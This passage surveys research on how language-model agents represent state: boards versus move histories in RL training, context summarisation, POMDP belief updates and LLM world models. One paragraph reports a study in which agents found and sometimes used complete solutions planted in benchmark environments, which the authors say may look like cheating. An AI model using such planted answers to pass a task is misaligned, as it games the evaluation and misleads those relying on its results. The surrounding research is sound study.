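### Training on boards instead of moves

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, measured how much the choice matters in training. They begin with a toy problem called a combination lock, which has ten states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. Every move gives a reward of −1 except the one that opens the lock, which gives 0.

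Two small neural networks were trained on this task with deep Q-learning, which teaches a network to estimate action values. The network that received the current state as input learned the combination within 30,000 steps. The one that received the list of all actions so far had not opened the lock after 800,000 steps. Even over the first ten decisions, there are 1,023 possible histories but only ten states.

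Yuan and Xie then trained two language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on Sudoku, Sokoban and Futoshiki. In Sokoban, the model pushes boxes to target squares. Futoshiki is a number puzzle like Sudoku, but with a smaller grid and "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells. The puzzles were fairly small, with six blanks in each Sudoku grid and six to ten steps in each Sokoban puzzle.

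Each model made one move at a time, and Yuan and Xie compared three versions of what it read before each move:

- the initial board and the list of moves so far;
- the current board alone;
- the current board with all earlier boards and moves.

All versions first imitated worked examples and then trained with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. The real puzzle program supplied the boards during this training, but in the test they came from a separate language model that Yuan and Xie had trained to predict the board after each move. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles.

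| Model | What it read | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Both | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Current board | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Both | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |

Models that read both the board and the list of moves did worse on every puzzle than models that read only the board, even though they had strictly more information. Yuan and Xie suggest that the extra history is redundant and gives the model accidental patterns to pick up. On harder puzzles than those in training, the board alone again beat the list of moves every time. For Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, the success rate was 31.6% with the board alone and zero with the list of moves.

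They also counted how many puzzles a model solved at least once in 128 attempts, because critics of reinforcement learning argue that it only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. On Sokoban, training with lists of moves reduced this figure for Qwen3-4B from 22% to 4%, while training with boards raised it from 28% to 81%. The figure fell by a few points even with boards where it was already close to 100%, as for Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku. The title's claim about breaking a ceiling therefore applies to puzzles the models could rarely solve at first.

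A list of moves contains enough information to solve these puzzles. When Yuan and Xie trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 24,000 worked Futoshiki examples instead of using reinforcement learning, it solved 57.9% of puzzles with lists of moves, close to the 62.5% it solved with boards. The gap between giving the model the board alone and giving it both the board and the moves mostly vanished, and Qwen2.5-3B did better with both on two of the three puzzles. The compact state seems to matter most when a model has to find solutions by trial and error. Sokoban is an exception, since even imitation reached only 2.2% with lists of moves.

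Yuan and Xie also replaced GRPO's estimated advantages with the true ones, so that each move was scored exactly and training involved less trial and error. Models given boards still did better on all three puzzles than models given lists of moves. Qwen2.5-3B solved 83.4% of the Sudoku grids with boards and 28.9% with lists. The remaining gap suggests that models with boards generalise better, because a board looks the same however the player reached it.

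Yuan and Xie conclude that the models given both the history and the current board relied mainly on the board, since accuracy fell almost to zero without it. But accuracy also fell when they removed only the history, from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku and from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban. Either the models used the history after all, or they performed poorly because the prompt format was unfamiliar.

### What the two bounds say

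Yuan and Xie also prove a bound on how far the best policy found in training can fall short of the optimal one. Write J for a policy's expected return, H for the number of steps and C for a coverage term. For a model that reads its action sequence, the bound is

J(π∗) − J(best policy found) ≤ H·ε_opt + H·√C_history·ε_stat

and for a model that reads a predicted state it is

J(π∗) − J(best policy found) ≤ H·ε_opt + H·√C_state·ε_stat + 2H³·ε_P

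The first term, ε_opt, measures how far training is from finished, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The second, ε_stat, is the error in the estimated advantages, and the coverage term C multiplies it. C compares how often the optimal policy and the current policy reach the same point. It is large if the optimal policy regularly reaches points that the current policy almost never visits and so has little experience of. The two versions of C differ only in what counts as the same point. C_history requires the same sequence of actions, and C_state requires only the same state and action.

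A Sudoku with six blanks, which can be filled in 720 orders, shows the difference. Suppose the current policy always writes correct digits but picks the next cell at random, while the optimal policy follows one fixed order. The current policy matches that order with probability 1/720, so C_history is 720. But different orders pass through the same boards, and the current policy produces even the rarest combination of board and move on the optimal route with probability 1/60. C_state is therefore 60, and the factor in front of ε_stat falls from about 27 to about 8. The gap widens quickly as the number of blanks increases.

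States reduce the coverage term only where several histories lead to the same state at the same step. Yuan and Xie illustrate their theory with the combination lock, drawing the histories as a branching tree and the states as a chain. But a policy can be in the tenth state at the tenth step only if it has made no mistakes, so a policy that guesses at random has the same coverage term in both versions. The network that read states had a different advantage, which the bound doesn't capture. After each mistake it returned to a state it had already visited, so whatever it learned there applied to the next attempt.

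The last term, 2H³·ε_P, accounts for the error from using predicted states, where ε_P is the probability that the predictor gets the next state wrong. The probability that a prediction has been wrong by any given step is at most H·ε_P, the resulting error in the advantage is at most 2H, and there are H steps. With ten steps and one wrong prediction in a thousand, the term is 2, when the highest possible return is 10. With one in a hundred, the term is 20, which exceeds the highest possible return, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

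Both the proof and the experiments assume somebody knows what the state is. In a puzzle, the board is the state by definition. Yuan and Xie expect the idea to carry over to other work. They suggest using a snapshot of the code with its latest logs for debugging, the lemmas proved so far for mathematics, and the most recent draft for revising a text. These proposals are plausible but harder to check against the condition for merging. For example, a snapshot of the code doesn't record which fixes have already failed, so an agent that reads only the snapshot may try them again.

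The other main limit of the experiments is that the models had to name a move without reasoning first. Yuan and Xie imposed this rule because, when they let Qwen3-4B reason about a Sudoku grid, it worked out several cells at once and predicted future boards in its own text. A model that does this can rebuild the board from a list of moves, so the performance gap between boards and move lists might be much smaller for models that can write down intermediate steps.

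### Reading the state or working it out again

In *Computation, Not Memory* (October 2026), Mouseli and Moayedi tested what reasoning does for an agent that must track a changing state. Their agent works in a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It must move the unlocked logs to an archive without touching a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message lists whether each file is locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background process switches one file's lock and announces which file it was, but not whether the file is now locked.

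The history always determines which files are currently locked. If a file started out locked and the process has switched it once, it is unlocked. An agent that reads only the most recent statement about the file will get this wrong. All observations and commands stayed in the prompt, so the agent always had the evidence it needed.

Mouseli and Moayedi separately varied whether the model reasoned before each command and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. They measured the percentage of its attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one. For Qwen3-8B, this rate was 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with it. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 15.2% without reasoning and between 3.4% and 4.8% with it. Keeping the earlier reasoning made almost no difference when the model reasoned before each command. For Qwen3-8B, it lowered the rate by half a percentage point,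 which is within the margin of error.

In this task, then, the models mostly recompute the state when they need it. Keeping their earlier reasoning in the prompt helped in some conditions, especially when the model did not reason before acting. It also helped when Mouseli and Moayedi doubled the task to sixteen commands. On the longer task, Qwen3-8B tried to touch a locked file 4.6% of the time with fresh reasoning alone, and 1.7% of the time when it also had its earlier reasoning.

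Notes become harmful when the situation changes after the model has written them. In 75 test cases, an earlier note correctly listed a file as unlocked, and an announcement then reported that the file's lock had switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with its notes, compared with 10 without them. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file's lock had switched once before, so the model may have confused the two announcements. In a rerun, numbering the announcements reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

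The models were much better at reading a stated value than at updating one. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether files were locked and scored how well its answers separated locked files from unlocked ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without reasoning, it scored 0.99 on files whose lock status had not changed since it was last stated, but 0.28 on files whose status had since switched an odd number of times, because it kept reporting the old value. When it reasoned before answering, the score on switched files rose to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on those files with or without reasoning.

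However, having the state in the prompt was not enough for the model to act well. In the runs without reasoning, 112 of Qwen3-8B's violations involved log files, and in 106 of these the history explicitly recorded that the file was locked and nothing had changed since. Mouseli and Moayedi also placed a correct table of every file's lock and location directly before the command. The table reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's attempts that hit a locked file from 49% to 32%, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. The model also attempted more moves with the table, so total violations rose from 21 to 32.

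This result seems to conflict with Yuan and Xie's, where an explicit state made a huge difference. The most likely reason is that Yuan and Xie trained their models on thousands of puzzles to turn a board into a move, whereas Mouseli and Moayedi inserted a table into the prompts of models that had not been trained to use it. A written state can be sufficient in the formal sense and still be of little use to a particular policy, because the policy has to work out what the state implies for the next action.

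In their clearest experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi took pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, and swapped the model's reasoning between them. When Qwen3-8B was given the locked history with reasoning from the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. It never did so with reasoning from the correct history. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the decision in at most two pairs. So the action depended on the reasoning text almost as if that text were the state, even though the full history was still in the prompt.

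The environment was small, and both models came from one developer. The history also stayed in the prompt throughout, so the state could always be recomputed, which is not guaranteed for many agents.

### When the system rewrites its own context

A language model can only read a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that works for hours produces more text than fits, so the surrounding program has to delete or summarise some of it. From then on, the shortened text is the state the model acts on.

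MiniMax (2026), a Chinese AI company, builds this into the MDP that it uses to train its M2 series of models as agents. The state sₜ is whatever the context window contains at that moment. The action aₜ is one complete response from the model, and oₜ is what the tools return. The next state is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where f can be any rule for updating the context. It may append the new text, cut off the oldest part or rewrite the whole history. MiniMax treats f as part of the environment, so the model does not need to know which of these has happened. Training uses each pair of context and response as a separate example, which lets the company train with hundreds of different agent programs, including some whose inner workings its system can't see.

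The formula does not make the context a Markov state. If f deletes something that still affects what the tools will return, the next observation depends on text that is no longer in sₜ. Yuan and Xie make the same point about summaries in general. Shortening a text does not ensure that histories with the same summary have the same future.

The choice of f mattered when MiniMax compared agents that kept all their earlier reasoning in the context with agents whose program removed it after each turn. Keeping the reasoning helped on all the agent benchmarks, most of all in long web searches and software engineering. Mouseli and Moayedi found that old reasoning added little over eight turns, but their result for sixteen turns agrees with MiniMax's. Rebuilding the state from a record of eight commands takes little work. MiniMax's agents can produce up to 192,000 tokens in one task, and their earlier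 reasoning contains plans and partial conclusions that would take a lot of work to derive again.

Aghajohari and colleagues take the opposite approach and delete nearly everything at regular intervals. In their method, Delethink, the model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program clears the context and restarts the model with the original question and the last 4,000 tokens it wrote. The program also keeps the first hundred tokens of the first chunk, in case they contain a plan. Five chunks give 24,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model never sees more than about 8,000 at once. Computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning instead of its square. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a small model to reason for about 94,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one H100 chip with the full history and 7 months with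 Delethink.

The program selects what to keep by position alone, so the model has to put anything it will need later near the end of each chunk. Reinforcement learning encourages this, because a chain of reasoning that loses an important result is less likely to earn the reward. On competition mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or slightly beat a version trained with its full history. It also kept improving when it reasoned for longer than it had in training, while the full-history version levelled off.

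Larger models could work this way without special training. Two of them, using chunks of 16,000 tokens, solved nearly the same competition problems as with their full history. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may already be roughly Markovian, since people who solve problems on paper tend to restate a result when they need it again. How much text the model carries over still matters. In the training runs, chunks of 4,000 tokens worked nearly as well as chunks of 8,000, but chunks of 2,000 were clearly worse throughout.

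Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task on which the method would fail and chose crosswords, where the solver needs every word found so far. The models did about as well as with their full history on 7 by 7 grids, but worse on 14 by 14 grids, because the filled-in grid can exceed what the program carries over. The researchers say the method could never work for finding facts scattered through a long document.

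A crossword solver that has lost a word can solve the clue again, but other losses are harder to repair. In the locked-file task, a sufficient summary needs only one lock value per file, but if it misses a single announcement, every later conclusion about that file is reversed until the agent checks the lock again. The check takes one command, but the agent has no reason to run it because the summary looks complete.

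Whether a fact matters can also depend on what happens later. The current arrangement of the blocks is a sufficient state for building the tower. But if the user then asks the agent to put the blocks back as it found them, an agent that kept only the current arrangement can't do so. It saw in its first observation that C was on A, but the finished tower is the same whatever the starting arrangement was. Facts the agent never observed are a different problem and call for a different kind of model. A designer can guard against losing observed facts by saving the full history in a file outside the context. The agent can then search for a detail, provided its summary contains enough for it to realise there is something to look for.

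## Planning when part of the situation is hidden

The agents in the previous sections could see the current state or work it out from what they had already seen. Many agents can't. A household robot can't see into a closed cupboard, and an agent on a shopping site can't read the shop's stock database. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) describes such tasks: its agent receives observations and does not see the state itself. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, define a POMDP by adding these parts to an MDP:

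- a set O of possible observations;
- an observation function Z(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′;
- an initial belief b₀, which gives the probability of each state at the start.

The belief b(s) is the probability that the current state is s, given the history. After an action a and an observation o, the agent updates it in two steps:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

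b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) · b̄(x)

The first line predicts the probability of each state after the action. The second applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by the chance of observing o in that state, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and a sensor identifies the correct door 85% of the time. After one report of "left", the probability that the prize is on the left is 0.85. After a second such report, it is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. The prediction step changes nothing because the prize stays where it is. If the prize switched doors with probability 0.1 between reports, the prediction step would lower the probability from 0.85 to 0.78 before the second report was used.

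### Turning beliefs into states

The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation. The current belief also determines how likely each observation is. Beliefs therefore have the Markov property even when single observations don't, and a planner can treat them as the states of a new MDP. Its reward r(b, a) is the average reward over the states the agent might be in, and its Bellman equation is

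V∗(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V∗(b′) ]

where b′ is the updated belief after observing o. This MDP is much harder to solve than the original, because even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that with an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Practical planners approximate.

An agent that knows b₀, P and Z can compute the belief from the history, but the history doesn't state it. The reports "left, left, right" and "right, left, left" both give the left door a probability of 0.85, but a language model may respond to them differently because they are different prompts. Chattopadhayay and Halder therefore compute the belief in a separate program and show the model only the resulting probabilities. *PABU* (2026) instead trains a language model to write a short text that serves as its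 belief, which avoids specifying P and Z but leaves the probabilities implicit.

### Two doors and the value of looking

Now a reliable look replaces the sensor and subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The prize is worth 1, and opening the wrong door ends the task with nothing. Opening a door at random is worth 0.5, while looking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent should look. Looking would be the better choice for any deduction below 0.5. It doesn't make either door a better bet on average, since the prize is still on the left half the time. The gain comes from choosing the door after seeing the result.

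A planner that solves each possible world separately misses this. In each world, the best plan is to open the door with the prize, which is worth 1, so the average across worlds is also 1, which no real agent can achieve. Neither plan includes looking, because looking would only reduce the reward by 0.1 when the prize's location is already known. But the two plans open different doors, and an agent that picks one of them gets 0.5 on average.

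An older approximation called QMDP averages the value of each action across the solved worlds. It gives 0.5 to each door and 0.9 to looking, so it chooses to look, but for the wrong reason, because it assumes that the agent will know the state after its next action, whatever that action is. If the agent could also wait without penalty, QMDP would value waiting at 1.0 and the agent would wait forever.

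Sometimes an action that advances the plan also reveals the hidden state. Suppose a camera above the blocks shows only the top block of each tower. It shows B and C, so A must be under one of them, and both cases are equally likely. The goal is six actions away if C is on A and four if B is on A. With the reward and discount used so far, an agent that knew where A was would average 0.66 over the two cases. An agent that doesn't know can achieve at most 0.60, by lifting B first. If A was under B, this is the first action of the shortest plan. If not, the agent has to put B back, but it now knows where A is. Lifting C first, or using one action to look from the side, yields only 0.59. QMDP gets this problem right because it assumes the state is known after the first action, and here the first lift does reveal it.

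### When the latest observation stands in for the state

Many papers on language agents define a POMDP and then plan as if it were an MDP. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) starts with hidden states and a policy that reads the whole history. It then says, "We treat textual observations as state representations", and trains a language model to predict the next state from the current one and an action. The agent uses this world model to predict several steps ahead before it acts. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof et al., 2026) also calls its tasks POMDPs, but defines each observation as a function of only the previous observation and action.

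This is harmless when the text describes everything that matters, as a list of block positions or a Sokoban board does, or when the missing details can't affect later rewards or observations. A web page backed by a database can leave out details that do matter. For example, two product pages can look identical when one shop has the item and the other has just sold its last one. Pressing "buy" then brings up a confirmation in one case and an error in the other, so no function of the page and the action can predict the result. A world model can at best give probabilities. If it writes out a single predicted page, the planner will treat a guess as a fact and find no value in checking the stock first.

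Restoring the history fixes only part of this. If an earlier page showed that a coupon had expired, the agent can find that fact in the full history even when the latest page omits it. But if the agent never saw the stock level, it can only form a belief about it from the history. Agents that save notes between tasks can also lose that uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (2026) observes that existing memory systems store firm conclusions, for instance about a user's preferences, when the agent has only partial evidence for them.

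Methods that use the shortcut can still perform well. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the trained version of *Imagine-then-Plan* succeeded in 85% of episodes with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 68% for a model that only imitated expert examples. But all the methods in that comparison used the same text format for states, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the shortcut lowered performance.

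### A language model as the source of the belief

In household tasks, someone has to supply the initial belief, and a language model has read a great deal about where people keep things. Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, used this knowledge in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which compares actions by averaging the results of many simulated futures. Their robot works in VirtualHome, a simulated apartment, where it has to find and move objects it can't see at first. The method works like this:

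1. The program repeatedly asks the language model where each object is likely to be. The answers form the initial belief.
2. For each simulated future, the search draws one complete arrangement of objects from the belief and treats it as true.
3. The search tree branches on actions and observations, so each node stands for a history.
4. The language model also suggests actions, and the search favours these when it decides what to try.
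5. The robot carries out the best action, observes the result, updates its belief and searches again.

The third step prevents the mistake made by the planner that solved each world separately. In the two-door problem, half the simulations would put the prize on the left and half on the right, but all of them start at the same node, so opening the left door from that node averages 0.5. After a look, the simulations divide between two nodes, each with its own best door, so looking averages 0.9.

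Zhao and colleagues assume that the planner knows what every action does and what the robot will see, and that neither involves chance. Updating the belief then only means discarding arrangements that contradict an observation. The language model's guesses matter more, because they can leave out the right arrangement, just as sampled actions can leave out the right action. If the model's answers never include the mug's actual location, a belief based only on those answers gives that location a probability of zero, and updating with Bayes' rule keeps it at zero.

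On complex and unfamiliar tasks, the combined system did much better than MCTS without a language model, and better than GPT-2 or GPT-3.5 choosing actions directly. Those models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but later systems still divide the work between a language model and a planner. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) combines beliefs from a language model with Bayesian updates and a search over beliefs. In *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026), the language model estimates the probability that each container holds the target, and a planner weighs these estimates when choosing where to search. The planner removes a container from consideration only after the robot has searched it, so a poor estimate can delay finding the target but can't prevent it.

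### When the rules themselves are unknown

An agent may see the whole situation and still not know how its actions work. In the earlier example, the agent might not know how often block A falls. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Reason for Future, Act for Now*, treat the unknown rules as a hidden variable θ that stays fixed while the agent acts, a model called a Bayesian adaptive MDP. The agent's history is evidence about θ, so the history plays the same role as in a POMDP.

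Their method, RAFA, keeps the history in a memory buffer and includes it in the prompts. One copy of the language model proposes a few actions, a second predicts their results, and a third scores the imagined futures. The agent carries out only the first action of the best future, stores what happened and plans again from the new state. It withholds new experience from the planner until it gets an unexpected reward in Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, or fails 20 times in a row in ALFWorld.

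With GPT-4, RAFA solved 93% of Game of 24 problems when it considered two actions per step, compared with 81% for Tree of Thoughts. Some of that difference comes from feedback rather than better planning, because Tree of Thoughts gets none from the environment. In a test on 134 ALFWorld tasks using a version of GPT-3, RAFA completed 99.25%, while Reflexion, which also learns from feedback, completed 92.54%. These results are from 2023 and 2024.

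Liu, Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the total value the agent loses because it doesn't know the rules:

Regret(T) = E[ Σₜ ( V∗(sₜ) − Vπₜ(sₜ) ) ]

The sum runs over T steps, and πₜ is the agent's policy at step t. The bound grows in proportion to √T, so the average loss per step halves when the agent acts for four times as long. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- Whatever is in the memory, the language model predicts the next state and reward with exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.
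- While the agent gains one bit of information about the rules, the amount it could still learn from any action shrinks by at most a fixed factor.
- If the predictions are accurate along the agent's own path, they are also fairly accurate in the states that the best policy would visit.
- The planner's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

The first assumption is the strongest, although the paper also discusses a weaker version that adds an error term to the bound. The third is needed because basic RAFA has no reason to explore. In the version the proof covers, the planner averages over all the rules that fit the memory and keeps this average fixed while it looks ahead. Suppose the unknown rule is which door hides the prize. Seeing the prize in an imagined future doesn't change the average, so opening a door afterwards still seems worth 0.5. Looking first therefore seems worth 0.4, so the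 agent opens a door at once.

Two variants of RAFA don't need the third assumption. One adds a bonus for actions that should reveal more about the rules. The other picks one set of rules at random from those that fit the evidence and plans as if it were correct. This variant explores by acting on different guesses over time, so it helps little when the first wrong guess ends the task.

Regret can also stay low despite this kind of failure, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the states the agent has actually reached. Guessing a door adds 0.5 to expected regret at the first step and nothing afterwards, because no policy can win once the task is over. Total expected regret therefore never exceeds 0.5, however long the agent runs, even though the agent loses half the time. The guarantee is more useful for tasks where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

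### Do language models look before they act?

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested GPT-4o on a classic version of the door problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other, and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the safer-looking door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two matching reports, the expected reward is about 6.7.

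When the model saw only the latest report, it opened a door without listening again in all 40 episodes and was right in 80% of them, for an average return of −12. Keeping a description of its own belief in words made no difference. When the prompt gave the exact probabilities, the model listened 1.45 more times on average and was right 95% of the time. Forty episodes is a small sample, and on a larger task about attacking a computer network, the differences in return were within the margin of error. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran out of budget for a planned comparison with an agent that reads its full history, so the experiment doesn't show that exact beliefs work better than that history.

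In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) used a problem with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can guess a box or check one first, and each check multiplies the final reward by a known discount. They gave 100 of these problems to Qwen3-8B and compared its choices with a fixed rule. Under that rule, the agent guesses the most likely box if its probability of holding the prize is above the discount, and otherwise checks that box.

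| Model reasons first | Prompt gives the probabilities | Follows the rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11% | 0.441 |
| Yes | No | 23% | 0.476 |
| No | Yes | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | Yes | 94% | 0.625 |

The increase from 23% to 94% is less surprising than it looks, since the model could not work out the right choice without the probabilities. The increase from 20% to 94% is more informative, because the model had the probabilities in both cases and needed to reason to use them. With three boxes, the rule that Ding and colleagues call optimal isn't always optimal. If the boxes are equally likely and the discount is 0.4, checking is the choice under the rule, but it is worth about 0.27, while guessing is worth 0.33. The rewards are therefore a better measure than the match with the rule.

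In most real tasks, the agent isn't given the probabilities. Ding and colleagues asked the same model how confident it was in its answers to factual questions. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusting the stated numbers with a simple curve fitted to other questions reduced the gap to 0.029, so the model's confidence contained useful information but was on the wrong scale. The original gap is also evidence against the assumption in RAFA's proof that a language model's probabilities match those from Bayes' rule.

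They also trained the model with reinforcement learning on a task where it had to read a file in an unknown format. It could test its assumptions about the format or run its code right away, and the penalty for each varied. The trained model always ran a test first, even when the penalty for running the code was small. When its prompt included estimated probabilities for each format, it adapted to the penalties, but the average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

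Choosing a good question is harder than deciding whether to ask one. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a version of Battleship where a player can either fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question about the hidden ships. It measures the expected reduction in uncertainty about the board from each question. This reduction is largest, at one bit, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and the answer is reliable. If the answer is wrong 15% of the time, the reduction from the same question falls to 0.39 bits. GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average of 42 human players, but 14.6% of GPT-4o's questions and 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's could not reveal anything new.

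Grand and colleagues then added a program that keeps a sample of possible boards. The language model proposes several questions and translates each into code, and the program runs the code on the sampled boards to find the most informative question. The program also picks the square most likely to contain a ship. It asks a question only when the answer should improve the next shot enough to justify the delay. With these additions, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against humans rose from 8% to 82%. The weaker model could evidently suggest useful questions but couldn't reliably identify them.

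Agents don't always use the information they find. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions inside the environments of three agent benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in 37–50%. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, more than 90% of runs displayed a command described as returning the full solution, and fewer than 7% used it. These results don't show whether an agent overlooked a solution or avoided it because using it looked like cheating. However, gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it found on Terminal-Bench 18% of the time with low reasoning effort and 46% with high effort, so too little reasoning probably explains some of the neglect.

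Training on tasks can also make agents explore less. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in three environments for up to 100 steps with no task except to gather useful information. Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% of the items on a checklist before reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks and 18.8% afterward.

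## Where the next state comes from

A planner needs the result of an action in advance, often for actions the agent will never take, so it must have a source for the transition function P(s′ | s, a). Systems built on language models get this function in four ways.

| Source of the next state | Cost of one step | Accuracy | States a planner can start from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appending the action to the text | Almost nothing | Exact for the text, but no information about the world | Any text |
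| Taking the action in the real environment | Milliseconds to hours, sometimes with lasting effects | Exact, though one try shows only one possible result | The current one, unless the environment allows resets or copies |
| Asking a language model to predict the result | At least one model call | Depends on the domain | Any state someone can describe |
| Running a program that a language model wrote | Almost nothing once the program exists | Exact if the program has the right rules | Any state in the program's format |

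Sharon's Blocksworld case study uses appending, so choosing "pick up A" adds those words to the state even if C is on top of A. The resulting text is the next state as this MDP defines it, but it doesn't record where any block is. An external simulator provides that information and checks the listed actions. Without the simulator, a search could build a long plan on an impossible action, because any action can be appended.

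The real environment avoids this problem, but it can usually provide next states only from the agent's current state. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) contrasts its setting, where the agent moves through an unknown environment without interruption, with earlier work that gave the agent a "reset" button. Lecture slides by Jamieson assume a generative model, a stronger form of access in which the planner can query a simulator with any state and action as many times as it likes. Tree search needs something close to this because it keeps returning to earlier states. A program can copy a software sandbox and try several commands from the same point, but it can't copy a live website or a conversation with a customer.

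Language models and programs both accept any state, but repeated queries to a language model estimate the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. In the earlier example, block A falls one time in five. A hundred runs of an accurate simulator would typically estimate that rate to within four percentage points. A hundred samples from a language model would estimate how often the model predicts a fall, which may be far from one in five.

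### GPT-4 as a game simulator

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, were the first to systematically measure how well language models predict transitions. Their dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about science and everyday tasks. They collected these by following a winning playthrough of each game and recording every valid action at most one step away from it. Each state lists every object in the game with its properties, such as its temperature or what it is inside.

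"Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?" tested whether GPT-4 could predict the next state of a text game from the current state, the player's action and, usually, the game's rules. The paper separates changes caused directly by the action from changes the environment makes by itself. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, the action changes the tap from off to on, and the environment then fills the cup with water.

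On a sample of 2,954 transitions, GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of the changes caused directly by the action, but at most 49.7% of those made by the environment. When it had to predict both together, it was right on at most 59.9% of the transitions in which something changed. It handled simple on-or-off properties well. Most of its mistakes were on properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperatures or camera settings.

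Four of the researchers also did the task and averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4. This comparison exaggerates the gap because they chose the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst. All these results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old.

### Do errors multiply?

Wang, Todd and colleagues conclude that such a simulator has limited practical use because errors accumulate. After ten steps, they calculate, its accuracy would be 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, give the general formula. If the chance of an error at step k is pₖ, the chance of at least one error in H steps is

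1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_H)

They add that this holds only if errors at different steps are independent, which they may not be. Suppose a model simulates six games in ten perfectly and gets every step of the other four wrong. Its one-step accuracy is 60%, and 60% of its ten-step simulations contain no mistakes. But the errors could also be spread so that every simulation contains at least one. With an average accuracy of 59.9%, anywhere from 0% to 59.9% of ten-step simulations could therefore be perfect. GPT-4's errors were probably correlated to some degree, because a model that can't calculate how water heats up will fail at every step of a game about heating water.

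The benchmark also doesn't measure what happens after the first mistake, because GPT-4 always received the true previous state. In a real simulation, its input would be its own previous prediction, so one mistake could lead to others. A later action can also erase a mistake. If a model wrongly places C on B and the hand then picks C up, the next state may be correct again.

The calculation also assumes that every mistake ruins the simulation. A wrong water temperature counts as a failed prediction even if the plan only requires turning off a lamp. A direct test would have an agent plan inside the model and then try the plan in the real environment.

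### Replaying imagined plans

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *From Word to World*. They trained small language models to predict the next observation in several text environments, using tens of thousands of recorded GPT-4o runs for each. Seven agents then attempted tasks inside the trained models, and the researchers replayed each agent's actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acted directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means that the replays succeeded as often as the direct attempts.

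The table shows results for a world model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over the seven agents. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, TextWorld consists of text adventures, and WebShop simulates an online shop.

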